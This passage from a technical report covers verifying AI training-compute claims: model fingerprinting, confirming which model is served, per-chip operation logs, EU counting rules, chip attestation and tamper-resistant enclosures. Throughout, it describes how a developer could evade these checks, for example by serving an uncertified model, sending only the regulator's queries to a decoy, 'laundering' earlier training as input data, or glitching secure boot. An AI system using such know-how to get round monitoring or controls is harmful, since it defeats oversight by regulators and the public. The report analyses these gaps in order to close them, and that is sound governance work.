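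Other tests compare how models behave. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, because its descendants tend to repeat the same mistakes. It caught 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that a model's late layers favour on 250 fixed prompts. In that test, 4-bit copies scored 0.82–0.85 against the originals, barely above the highest score for two different models, 0.81. Such tests could help a regulator find an undeclared parent, but they cannot supply the missing operation count.

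### Checking which model is in use

A true certificate for K does not show that K is the model answering users. Aguirre and Millet warn that a provider could have one model audited and then deploy another. To evade a compute limit, a developer would certify a small model and serve a larger one. Most research on this problem addresses the opposite fraud, in which a provider charges for an expensive model and serves a cheap one, and some of the resulting methods work much less well for enforcing compute limits.

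Protected hardware gives the most exact check. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), an isolated part of the machine hashes the weights once at start-up and signs the hash. It then signs each output along with the input and the signed hash. A verifier can compare this hash with the one in the certificate. If the certificate contains a randomised commitment, the hardware also needs r. The method covers only signed answers, so the rules would have to require a signature on every answer. Customers cannot arrange this for themselves, because it needs the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assessed 50 defences and found this was true of every cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider. A regulator could make that cooperation compulsory.

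A verifier with access to the certified weights can also regenerate some of the answers and compare them. For a closed model, this would have to happen inside a protected device. An exact match is unlikely, because chips round their results and the order of the additions varies with the hardware and the number of other requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most likely next word. In the paper's Token-DiFR method, both sides use the same random seed, which removes most of the remaining freedom in choosing tokens (words or pieces of words). More than 98% of the tokens then match, and the verifier measures how far the others deviate. With 300 tokens, this separated 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly. The smallest changes were harder to detect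 when the verifier and the provider used different hardware, at least for one of the three models tested.

Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed versions of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens. But it is poorly suited to compute limits, because a provider can produce text by any means and then run it through the certified model to get the correct internal values. This doesn't help a provider that wants to save money, since it still has to run the expensive model. A developer hiding a large model, however, would only have to run the small certified one alongside it, which takes little extra compute. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and keeps about a kilobyte of data per token for later audits. The paper's analysis of strategic cheating also assumes that the provider is trying to cut costs.

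Other tests need only the service's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for harmless differences in settings, and counts the answers that still look odd. *KBF* (2026) asks questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and *AgentProv* (2026) records which software tools a model selects. *CertClaim* (2026) tried two older tests, MET and LLMmap, on a coding assistant and scored them on a scale from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect separation.

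| Test | What the test had to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *API-TAIL* | Another model answering about 10% of 200 requests | Detection rate of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings; at most 6.9% false alarms on any of 26 honest services |
| *KBF* | 155 substitutions across 16 commercial services | All 155 detected; no false alarms in 16 controls |
| *AgentProv* | Substitutions among 630 pairs of models | All detected |
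| MET, in *CertClaim* | A different model behind a coding assistant | Score of 0.647; 14.3% false alarms |
| LLMmap, in *CertClaim* | The same | Score of 0.712; 4.8% false alarms |

*KBF*'s perfect results are of limited use to a regulator investigating a developer, because *KBF* compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one. When the developer is the suspect, its official service is not an independent reference, so the regulator would first need reference answers generated from the certified weights in a protected environment.

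Closely related models are also hard to tell apart. In one *API-TAIL* setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The test never caught the substitute when it handled 10% of requests, and caught it only 7% of the time when it handled 25%. This is worrying because the easiest way to evade a compute limit may be to certify a checkpoint just below it, continue training, and serve the resulting model, which would be very closely related to the certified one.

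A developer might also recognise the regulator's questions and send only those to the certified model. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider does not adapt to their test in this way. A regulator could instead collect answers that ordinary users had already received and have a protected device check them with Token-DiFR. The rules would then have to require the developer to record the random seed for each answer when it is generated.

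## Counting the operations that produced the model

Besides the hash, a certificate needs a count of the operations, and no counting method is exact. For a claim of the form "fewer than L", undercounting is the more serious error because the devices may then sign a false claim. If they overcount and the total is still below L, the claim is true anyway. The verifier therefore needs an upper bound, a figure that the true total cannot exceed, but the bound doesn't have to be close to the true total. Overcounting does reduce how much compute the developer can safely use. If a method can overcount by up to 40%, a developer with a limit of 10²⁶ operations has to stop at about 7.1 × 10²⁵ to be sure of getting its certificate.

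European law currently requires an estimate of training compute, not an upper bound. The European Commission (2025) accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have taken 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵. Only a reported figure below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ would show that the model stayed under the threshold. An estimate with the same margin of error would not show that K, at 8.5 × 10²⁵, stayed under a limit of 10²⁶.

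### A separate count for every chip

Petrie and Aarne describe how a developer could understate its training compute if a regulator relied on it to report how many chips it used, for how long and for what. A developer with its own data centre might report that 80% of its computing went on answering users and 20% on training, when the whole site was working on one training run, and so declare a fifth of the true figure. It could also present one long run as several unrelated short ones. Petrie and Aarne propose counting every operation that could have influenced the finished weights, whatever the developer says it was for.

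The method needs a version of the guarantee processor called the Interlock, placed so that all data entering or leaving an AI chip has to pass through it. Each Interlock counts its own chip's operations and keeps a log of the counts it receives from others. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator switches every chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. Each Interlock creates a new session identifier for itself and sets the count for that session to zero.
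3. Whenever a chip sends data to another chip, its Interlock sends its entire log ahead of the data.
4. The receiving Interlock reads the log first. It adds any sources it does not have yet, and for each source it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Let cᵢ(s) be the count for source s in chip i's log. When chip i receives data from chip k, its Interlock sets cᵢ(s) to max(cᵢ(s), cₖ(s)) for every s. The total behind chip i's data is the sum of cᵢ(s) over all sources. Keeping the higher count is correct because each source's count only rises, so a later count includes the earlier one.

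A single running total would count some work twice, though it would be simpler. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | Single total at A | Single total at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | 2,000 | 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
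| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |

The log gives the correct count, 3,000, while the single total at A has reached 5,000. The error grows quickly because chips in a training run exchange results repeatedly. Suppose two chips do one operation each and then keep swapping results, each adding the other's total to its own. The totals double with every swap and pass 10²⁶ after 87 swaps. This overcounting could not produce a false certificate, but it would prevent developers from obtaining a true one.

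The new session identifier prevents undercounting, which is the dangerous kind of error here. Suppose a chip does 5,000 operations, restarts, and does another 3,000. If it kept its old identifier, its Interlock would report 3,000, the other Interlocks would keep the 5,000 they already had, and the later 3,000 would be missing from the total. With a new identifier, the log gets a second line, and the two lines add up to 8,000.

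Chips may also begin sending a result before they finish computing it, so the log could be out of date by the time the last of the data leaves. Petrie and Aarne propose that the Interlock add an allowance to its own count in advance. The Interlock then holds back incoming data until the transmission ends, so that nothing new can influence the output, and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds the allowance. Each chip's count is too high by at most one allowance, however many messages it sends, because each new count replaces the last.

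This log, the compact tally described earlier, takes up only about 30 megabytes even for a million chips. A full record of the operations on that many chips would grow faster than a solid-state drive can write. A fast modern network card can move 100 gigabytes a second, so it would send the log in 0.3 milliseconds. The log adds little to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange, though the overhead would be larger for chips that send many small messages. Processors at intermediate points in the network could shorten the log by adding up the counts for groups of chips.

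The method mostly overcounts. The log includes everything a chip has done since the operator last switched it on, so an unrelated job adds to the model's total unless the operator restarts the chip afterwards. However, Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that the method could undercount by missing work towards messages that a chip never sends. Suppose 100 chips each write a solution to a mathematics problem, check it, and send it to the training chips only if it is correct. If 90 of the solutions are wrong, the operations those 90 chips performed never reach the log.

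### Earlier training disguised as data

A log that starts at zero can also miss operations performed before the run. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, save the weights, restart the chips and load the file as if it were ordinary training data. After another 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the log would show half the true total. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". A developer could do the same with two clusters running side by side, by feeding each cluster's results to the other as outside data.

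One defence is to make the developer account for its inputs. The Interlock hashes any data that comes from outside and logs the hash and the amount of data. An auditor later inspects the data, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample, and signs a statement that the data with the hash came from people. A plain file of weights would fail the inspection. Text written by an earlier model is harder to catch, and the European Commission accepts that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The auditor would have to trace where the text came from, since reading it may not be enough.

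Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, provided the Interlocks keep a running total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so bringing it in under an allowance of ten megabytes a day would take more than 500 years.

The other defence is to delay outside data. The Interlock accepts it only if an auditor, or the history of a public blockchain, shows that the data's hash has existed for some minimum time. For clusters running side by side, a delay of seconds might be enough, because chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly. The Interlock could impose this delay itself by storing the data. For training runs that follow one another, the delay would have to last months.

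Petrie and Aarne give an example in which the chips stop at 10²⁶ operations and outside data must be three months old. Reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and at least 30 months, which is slightly too high. On the 100,000 chips of the earlier example, each run lasts about 29 days, so the ten runs add more than nine months and bring the total to about three years. A cluster ten times as large would finish in about 28 months.

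A developer could also train ten models in parallel, wait only once, and merge their weights. The result would probably be weaker than a model from a single run of 10²⁷ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research service, notes that merging two independently trained models adds up their compute without raising their capabilities in proportion.

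A more basic weakness of delay is that it slows the developer down without making the compute claim accurate. After the second run in the sequence, the log shows 10²⁶ operations for a model that took 2 × 10²⁶, so a certificate covering the model's whole history would be false. A system that relies on delay can truthfully certify only the operations since the data entered, and it should state the minimum age of that data. A claim about the whole history needs audited inputs and a signed claim for any earlier model that went into the run.

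Both defences also work only if no data can get around the Interlocks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that tampering with a few devices could be enough to bridge supposedly separate clusters and secretly pass averaged gradients between them.

### Measuring a single chip

The method so far assumes that each Interlock has a count of the operations its own chip has performed, but Petrie and Aarne leave open how it would get that count. One source is the chip's performance counters, which record events such as arithmetic operations and memory accesses. These counters are the most direct evidence, but outsiders cannot easily audit the proprietary chip that contains them, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's design.

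O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Multiplying the number of cycles by the most operations the chip can do in one cycle gives an upper bound, but often a very loose one. The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip, while the chips that trained K sustained 400 trillion. If those chips were H100s and every cycle were counted at peak speed, K's total would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice the limit, and the developer could not prove that K was actually under it.

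Instruction scanning gives a tighter figure. A processor reads the kernels, the small programs sent to the chip, and counts the operations each one needs. Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix, for example, takes about 2mkn operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. The count is reliable only if the chip carries out the instructions it receives and nothing else. The guarantee processor could recompute a random part of each result, which would expose a calculation that the chip had not done as declared. This check would miss any extra work the developer did not declare, which could put the true total above the claimed ceiling.

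Power readings could help count operations, because a chip that does more work generally draws more power. They are also difficult to falsify without physical modifications, and an existing flexHEG prototype takes them at high resolution. Converting them into a number of operations is less reliable, because a chip can usually do more operations per unit of energy when it works with shorter, less precise numbers, and some energy goes to moving data rather than arithmetic. Calculating an upper bound from power alone would require assuming that all the energy went to the operations that use the least energy, which would overstate the count for most honest runs.

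Petrie and Aarne favour using several independent sources, since anyone cheating would have to falsify all of them. For example, instruction scanning could provide the count, while power readings show whether the chip was busy when it should have been idle. If two sources disagree and nobody can explain why, a claim that training used fewer than a certain number of operations should be based on the higher figure.

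### Estimates without special hardware

Until chips have Interlocks, developers and regulators can estimate the total with one of two formulas from the European Commission. The hardware formula is C = N × T × H × U, where N is the number of chips, T is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. In one worked example, a language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ operations at an assumed utilisation of 50%. If the real utilisation was 40%, the true figure was a fifth lower.

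The architecture formula is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. D includes repeats, so for another model in the guidelines, which was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, D is about 10 trillion. The formula suits only some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

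Erben and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). The mean makes sense for a regulator that wants a single best estimate, but it is not an upper bound. If the methods gave 8 × 10²⁵ and 1.12 × 10²⁶, the mean would be about 9.5 × 10²⁵, and the developer would appear to be below a limit of 10²⁶ that it may well have exceeded.

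Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations, as long as these make up less than 20% of the total. If the tracked count is 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the true total could be almost 1.06 × 10²⁶. They consider such errors tolerable because regulators set thresholds by orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for deciding which models deserve attention, but a signed statement about a precise limit needs a stricter rule.

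Cloud providers can use the hardware formula to estimate each customer's compute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes this in case the United States limits how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. The provider collects its allocation and billing records, then multiplies peak speed by utilisation, active seconds and the number of chips for each of a customer's jobs. It adds up the jobs and checks the result against the total hours billed. If it cannot measure utilisation, it uses a default figure or infers the compute from power consumption. Avellar and Grunewald selected methods that could start within about a year, so this audit could be in use well before any network of Interlocks.

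The audit measures everything a customer did, which may include much more than training one model. This can help when the claim is that a training run used fewer than a given number of operations. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100 chips for 50 days. Even if every chip ran at its full 989 trillion operations a second, the total would be only 8.5 × 10²⁴, so the provider can rule out a run of more than 10²⁵ on those chips without looking at the customer's work. A default utilisation of 40% would give a more realistic estimate, but the result would no longer be an upper bound.

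The peak speed also has to match the type of arithmetic. The H100's 989 trillion operations per second is its speed with 16-bit numbers, and it is about twice as fast with 8-bit ones. If the customer might have trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling rises to 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations and the provider can no longer rule out a larger run.

Customers can also divide their work among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share usage data, as banks share information to detect fraud. They rate the audit as moderately effective, since a sophisticated customer could still find ways around it. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to do the calculation.

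### Which operations count in law

Even a perfect count of the chips' operations would not settle whether a model is below a legal threshold, because some operations do not count toward it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which ones do. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the European Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority, but the Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

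The guidelines still appear to be the main reference. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the end of July, gives the guidelines' 10²³ criterion for general-purpose models as current. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has also published answers to questions about the compute thresholds and other parts of the rules.

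The general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. An annex applies this to particular cases:

| Use of compute | Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|
| Initial training, fine-tuning and other direct updates to the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merged or used as a starting point | Yes |
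| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

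These rules are for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the guidelines count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. A model can therefore have one total for the 10²³ criterion and a higher one for the 10²⁵ threshold.

The rule on synthetic data can greatly increase the total. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. If the samples are equally long and come from a model the same size as the one being trained, generating them takes about 200 × P operations for each token of a sample's length (2 × P for each of the 100). Training on the selected 10 takes 60 × P (6 × P for each). A developer that applied the 6 × P × D formula only to the training tokens would report 60 × P of the 260 × P operations, or 23%.

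Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because the model must produce many attempts before the developer can reward the good ones. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning step would have missed 99.8% of the work. The difference is smaller for language models, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used about 20% of its compute after the initial training. For Llama 3 405B, an older model, they estimate that supervised fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute as the initial training.

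Erben and colleagues use a different test from the guidelines. They would count an operation if it updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating AlphaGo Zero's games would count, because the games would be of little use for training a different system. The test would mostly exclude the compute used to generate graded answers that other developers could reuse, whereas the guidelines count that compute if the developer keeps the answers private. The guidelines leave some cases unclear too. For example, the annex excludes the compute for training a reward model but does not mention the compute for running it.

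Distillation leaves the largest gap between the legal total and the compute that shaped a model. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps it for internal use. The developer then uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to generate training text with the parent and another 4 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller model on that text. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's total is 7 × 10²⁴. The developer could truthfully certify that the smaller model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, although much of its ability came from a model trained with fifty times that many. An Interlock log that tracked the parent's text into the smaller model would show more than 5 × 10²⁶.

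The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Training a given model on a given dataset with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers therefore leaves the official total unchanged, although it may take only about half as much chip time. A regulator that estimated the total from chip time and the chip's 16-bit speed would then count only about half the operations. The European threshold refers to floating-point operations, so it is less clear how it would treat training with integers. California's law avoids this uncertainty by naming both integer and floating-point operations.

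Fine-tuning by the original developer adds to the total. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A certificate that gives only a combined ceiling for the original training and the modification would not show whether the modification passed the threshold, so the modifying company needs a separate claim about its own share.

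A developer whose Interlock total is below the limit can ignore most of these exclusions, because leaving operations out would only lower the figure. It would still have to add any synthetic samples that its chips generated but never sent. A developer with a higher total has to show which operations the law lets it subtract. Repeated calculations are a common example. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory, they do about 8 × P operations per token instead of 6 × P, so the counters would show about 1.13 × 10²⁵ for a model with a legal total of 8.5 × 10²⁴. Instruction scanning could identify the repeats and remove them from the count.

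The log leaves out most exploratory research automatically. If an experiment's only contribution is what the researchers learned, no data passes from the experimental chips to the training chips, apart from a few settings that somebody types in. A reward model's scores do flow into the training run, so the log also includes everything recorded on the reward model's chips, including its training. To subtract the compute used for that training, the developer would have to restart those chips before using the model to score answers, so that the training and the scoring appear under different session identifiers.

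## Having chips measure and sign the claim

Even if the Interlocks count K's operations correctly, the verifier might not trust the total, because the devices sit in the developer's building, where the developer controls the power, the network and physical access. The developer might alter the total before a device signs it, or replace the counting program with one that reports less. The verifier therefore needs evidence that a genuine device ran the agreed program. Attestation is meant to provide that evidence by having a chip use a key stored inside it to sign a statement of what hardware and software produced a result.

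### From a secret key to a signed claim

The chain of trust starts with a secret key in protected storage on the chip. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key, so outsiders can tell a real chip from a program imitating one. Anyone who extracted the secret key could use an ordinary laptop to sign any claim about any model.

Secure boot controls what software the chip runs. When the chip powers on, it starts a small program fixed at the factory, which checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware (the low-level code that operates the device) and blocks any that is unsigned. The firmware can check the next layer of software in the same way, and so on up to the program that counts operations. Petrie and Aarne also describe rollback protection, which blocks old versions of the firmware. Without it, a developer could reinstall a signed version with a known flaw.

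A valid signature shows that the manufacturer approved the software, but not which approved version is running. The chip therefore also measures its software by hashing each piece before running it and combining that hash with the value so far. If m is the value so far and s is the next piece, the new value is H(m | H(s)), in the notation used earlier for hash trees. Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the final value. The verifier compares this final value with a reference measurement, the value that the agreed software should produce.

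These hashes describe the software as it loads. Confidential computing protects the software while it runs by placing it in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the owner and the operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware encrypts data before it leaves this area. This prevents an administrator from changing the tally during a run and a cloud provider from reading its customer's weights.

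Finally, the chip signs a message. The counting program first creates a signing key of its own. The chip signs the measurement together with the program's public key and the verifier's fresh challenge, and the program can then sign the sentence about K. The verifier makes four checks:

1. The manufacturer's certificate covers the chip's key.
2. The measurement matches the reference.
3. The challenge is the one the verifier sent.
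4. The signature on the sentence about K matches the program's public key in the chip's message.

If all four succeed, the verifier knows which program produced the sentence. It still has to study that program, because one that miscounts will produce a false total with a valid attestation.

An attacker with physical access can try to break the chain at secure boot. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common method is to replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Repeating the check and comparing the results can defend against this. Baker and colleagues add that the first program to run is often burned into the chip, so no update can repair a flaw in it. They also note that malicious firmware might report the hash of honest firmware, and that the verifier may have to physically scan the memory of some chips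 to rule this out.

### What current AI chips can attest

Nvidia already sells chips with most of these features, mainly to customers who want to protect models and data on somebody else's machines. How well the chips would work for a training run depends largely on how many of them one protected group can contain.

| Generation of Nvidia chips | Largest protected group | Encryption between the chips |
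|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 chips and 4 switches | No |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 chips | Yes |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 chips and 36 central processors | Yes |

On Hopper systems, Nvidia left the NVLink connections (the fast links between neighbouring chips) unencrypted to improve performance, although the attestation covers the chips and the switches. Blackwell chips have dedicated hardware for encrypting these links, but the software took longer. In August 2025, Nvidia (2025) still listed only single-chip protection for the B200. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for a later product include the multi-chip mode, and a user in the company's forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirmed that systems with eight B200s were working. The Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack, as VentureBeat reports. Rubin is now in production,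 and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

K's 85,000 chips would fill 10,625 eight-chip servers, or about 1,180 racks of 72 chips. Each server or rack can attest to its own configuration, but a claim about K also needs software that authenticates the traffic between them, counts the operations in each and combines the counts. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* requires all the AI chips in a protected server to belong to one confidential virtual machine (an isolated software computer). This suits large training runs better than it suits sharing a server among several customers.

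Protection appears to slow the chips only slightly. By Nvidia's own figures, its protected chips answer users' requests at up to 98% of their unprotected speed. That is the best case, and training could slow down more because it exchanges far more data between servers than answering requests does. If training also slowed by 2%, K's 29-day run would take about 14 hours longer.

A few projects already use such hardware to record how a developer trained a model. AICert, described earlier, does this for fine-tuning with a separate security chip. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on credible training records based on trusted execution environments. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the central processor and the AI chip sign both a record of the software loaded at the start and a temporary session key. The session key then signs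 all code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that this software ran as claimed. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the auditor with an automatic check, after which the session key would sign a certificate that the model had passed. This certificate would be very close to the short claim and would need no new hardware.

The weakness of this approach is that someone with physical access to the chips may be able to tamper with them. Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers have since published physical attacks on confidential computing, and vendors have generally replied that they did not design the technology to stop such attacks. That answer is reasonable for a cloud customer, whose provider has guards and a reputation to protect, but it is less reassuring for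 a compute claim, because the party being checked owns the machines. Petrie and Aarne still think the protection may be enough for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack its own hardware.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues describe how secure boot in AI chips and central processors could support signed workload certificates without a second processor. Secure boot would ensure that each machine runs system software that the prover cannot replace. The procedure has four steps:

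1. The prover declares, in a fixed format, whether a workload is training or inference (running a finished model), and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The code it loads serves as its declaration of the code.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the data it observes during the run.
3. The software checks whether the declared model, data and code satisfy the rule, such as a compute ceiling or a required test score.
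4. A verdict leaves the cluster, or a certificate for a log that the verifier can have checked later in a protected environment.

The second step ensures that the certificate contains the hash of the right model. Without it, a developer could declare the location of a small decoy while the chips train a much larger model elsewhere in memory. Hashing whatever comes out of the cluster at the end would not be enough, because a developer could encode the real weights in a harmless-looking file. The software can instead look for expected patterns, such as the weights taking part in operations that pool results from all the chips during training, but disguised weights would still be hard to recognize.

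The verifier can run its own test inside a trusted execution environment, which hides the test from the developer and stops them from designing a workload to pass it. Limiting the test's output to a few bits reduces how much it can reveal about the model.

A prover could also build a cluster from compliant chips and a few chips without the required software. The latter could exchange data without logging it, or a malicious central processor could send unrecorded instructions to a compliant chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip should demand proof that the others are running the approved software, in the form of a certificate signed by the verifier, and encrypt the connection afterwards. The approved software must also remain in place after the check. One option is a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware and that nobody can turn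 back. (Showing that the prover has handed over every certificate is a separate problem.)

Trusting the system software means trusting a lot of code. The Linux operating system contains millions of lines, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. The verifier may not need to trust all of this software, because a hypervisor, which isolates virtual machines from each other, can protect the checks even if the operating system is compromised. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a hypervisor would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

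### A separate processor on the data path

Workload certificates show most directly what an AI chip does, but the verifier has to trust the security features of a complicated, proprietary chip. The flexHEG design moves the checks to the guarantee processor, which is small and simple enough for outsiders to audit. The Interlock sits on the data path, so it doesn't need access to the AI chip's internals.

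Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, so that it can check samples of the chip's arithmetic. For the Interlock, they favour adapting or replacing the network card, which connects each server to the rest of the data centre. Operators can swap network cards without redesigning the AI chip, and many cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. The card also handles much less traffic. A modern one carries about 100 gigabytes a second, while an H100 exchanges about 3,000 with its memory and 900 with neighbouring chips over NVLink.

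The lower traffic also means that the Interlock can measure less. Data that chips exchange over NVLink never reaches the network card, so the enclosure would have to contain every chip in an NVLink-connected group, and the Interlock would have to count their work together. Baker and colleagues likewise note that network taps further from the chip are easier to install but may be less useful for verification. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody has published how much performance is lost when a guarantee processor handles all of a chip's traffic.

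The connections between Interlocks need encryption, or a developer could insert unrecorded data on the way. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure for setting up these links, the operator declares which devices will send data to which others, and each guarantee processor looks up its recipients' public keys. The processor then creates a random session key and sends each recipient a separately encrypted copy. From then on, only the declared devices can read the data it sends. The public keys can come from a table stored on the device or from an outside authority, which can then approve or refuse the cluster before training starts.

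Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory about 11%, and encrypting data sent to the wider network about 0.5%. Dedicated hardware could do this encryption without slowing the chip much.

To save effort, each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. A compromised device could therefore read and forge messages from every device that sends it data. For a compute claim, a forged message might carry weights with an incomplete log of the operations that produced them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with its permanent secret key, which the recipients do not have. This would expose forgeries after the fact.

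### The enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure around the AI chip and the guarantee processor shows inspectors whether somebody has opened it. This may be enough for a claim about a finished training run, if inspectors can visit and penalties for tampering are severe. Data centres already have cameras, and nuclear inspectors have long experience with seals, although attackers can apparently defeat some older seals.

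A tamper-responding enclosure reacts to tampering automatically. In one version, a fine mesh of conductors runs through the wall, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties. If someone drills through the mesh, the readings change and the device wipes its secret key, so it can no longer sign claims. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Another version derives the secret key from the electrical properties of the wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key and no battery is needed. However, the measurement may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks.

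A device that enforces rules needs a stronger response to tampering, because a developer willing to be caught could otherwise break the enclosure and keep using the chip. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to destroy the chip, including a surge from charged capacitors and a small amount of material that burns intensely. A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, described experiments with GPU self-destruction using commercially available products.

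Heat makes a secure enclosure harder to design. A single B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure's wall has to let air or liquid through or conduct heat very well. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but the more chips it contains, the sooner one will fail, and opening the enclosure for repairs gives an attacker an opportunity. Operators could instead include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside.

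No enclosure on the market is known to be safe against a determined state. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such equipment, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the standard was not explicitly designed to cover state attackers.

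Ansari argues that making tampering detectable, as in nuclear inspections, is a more suitable goal than preventing it entirely. Petrie and Aarne similarly expect that a developer could not tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. This is less convincing for the short claim, which one compromised device at the end of the chain could forge. To reduce that risk, the rules could have the verifier choose several devices at random to check the receipts and sign the total.

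### Who may change the software

Whoever controls the guarantee processor's updates can install a program that miscounts or spies. On ordinary devices, the manufacturer controls updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it.

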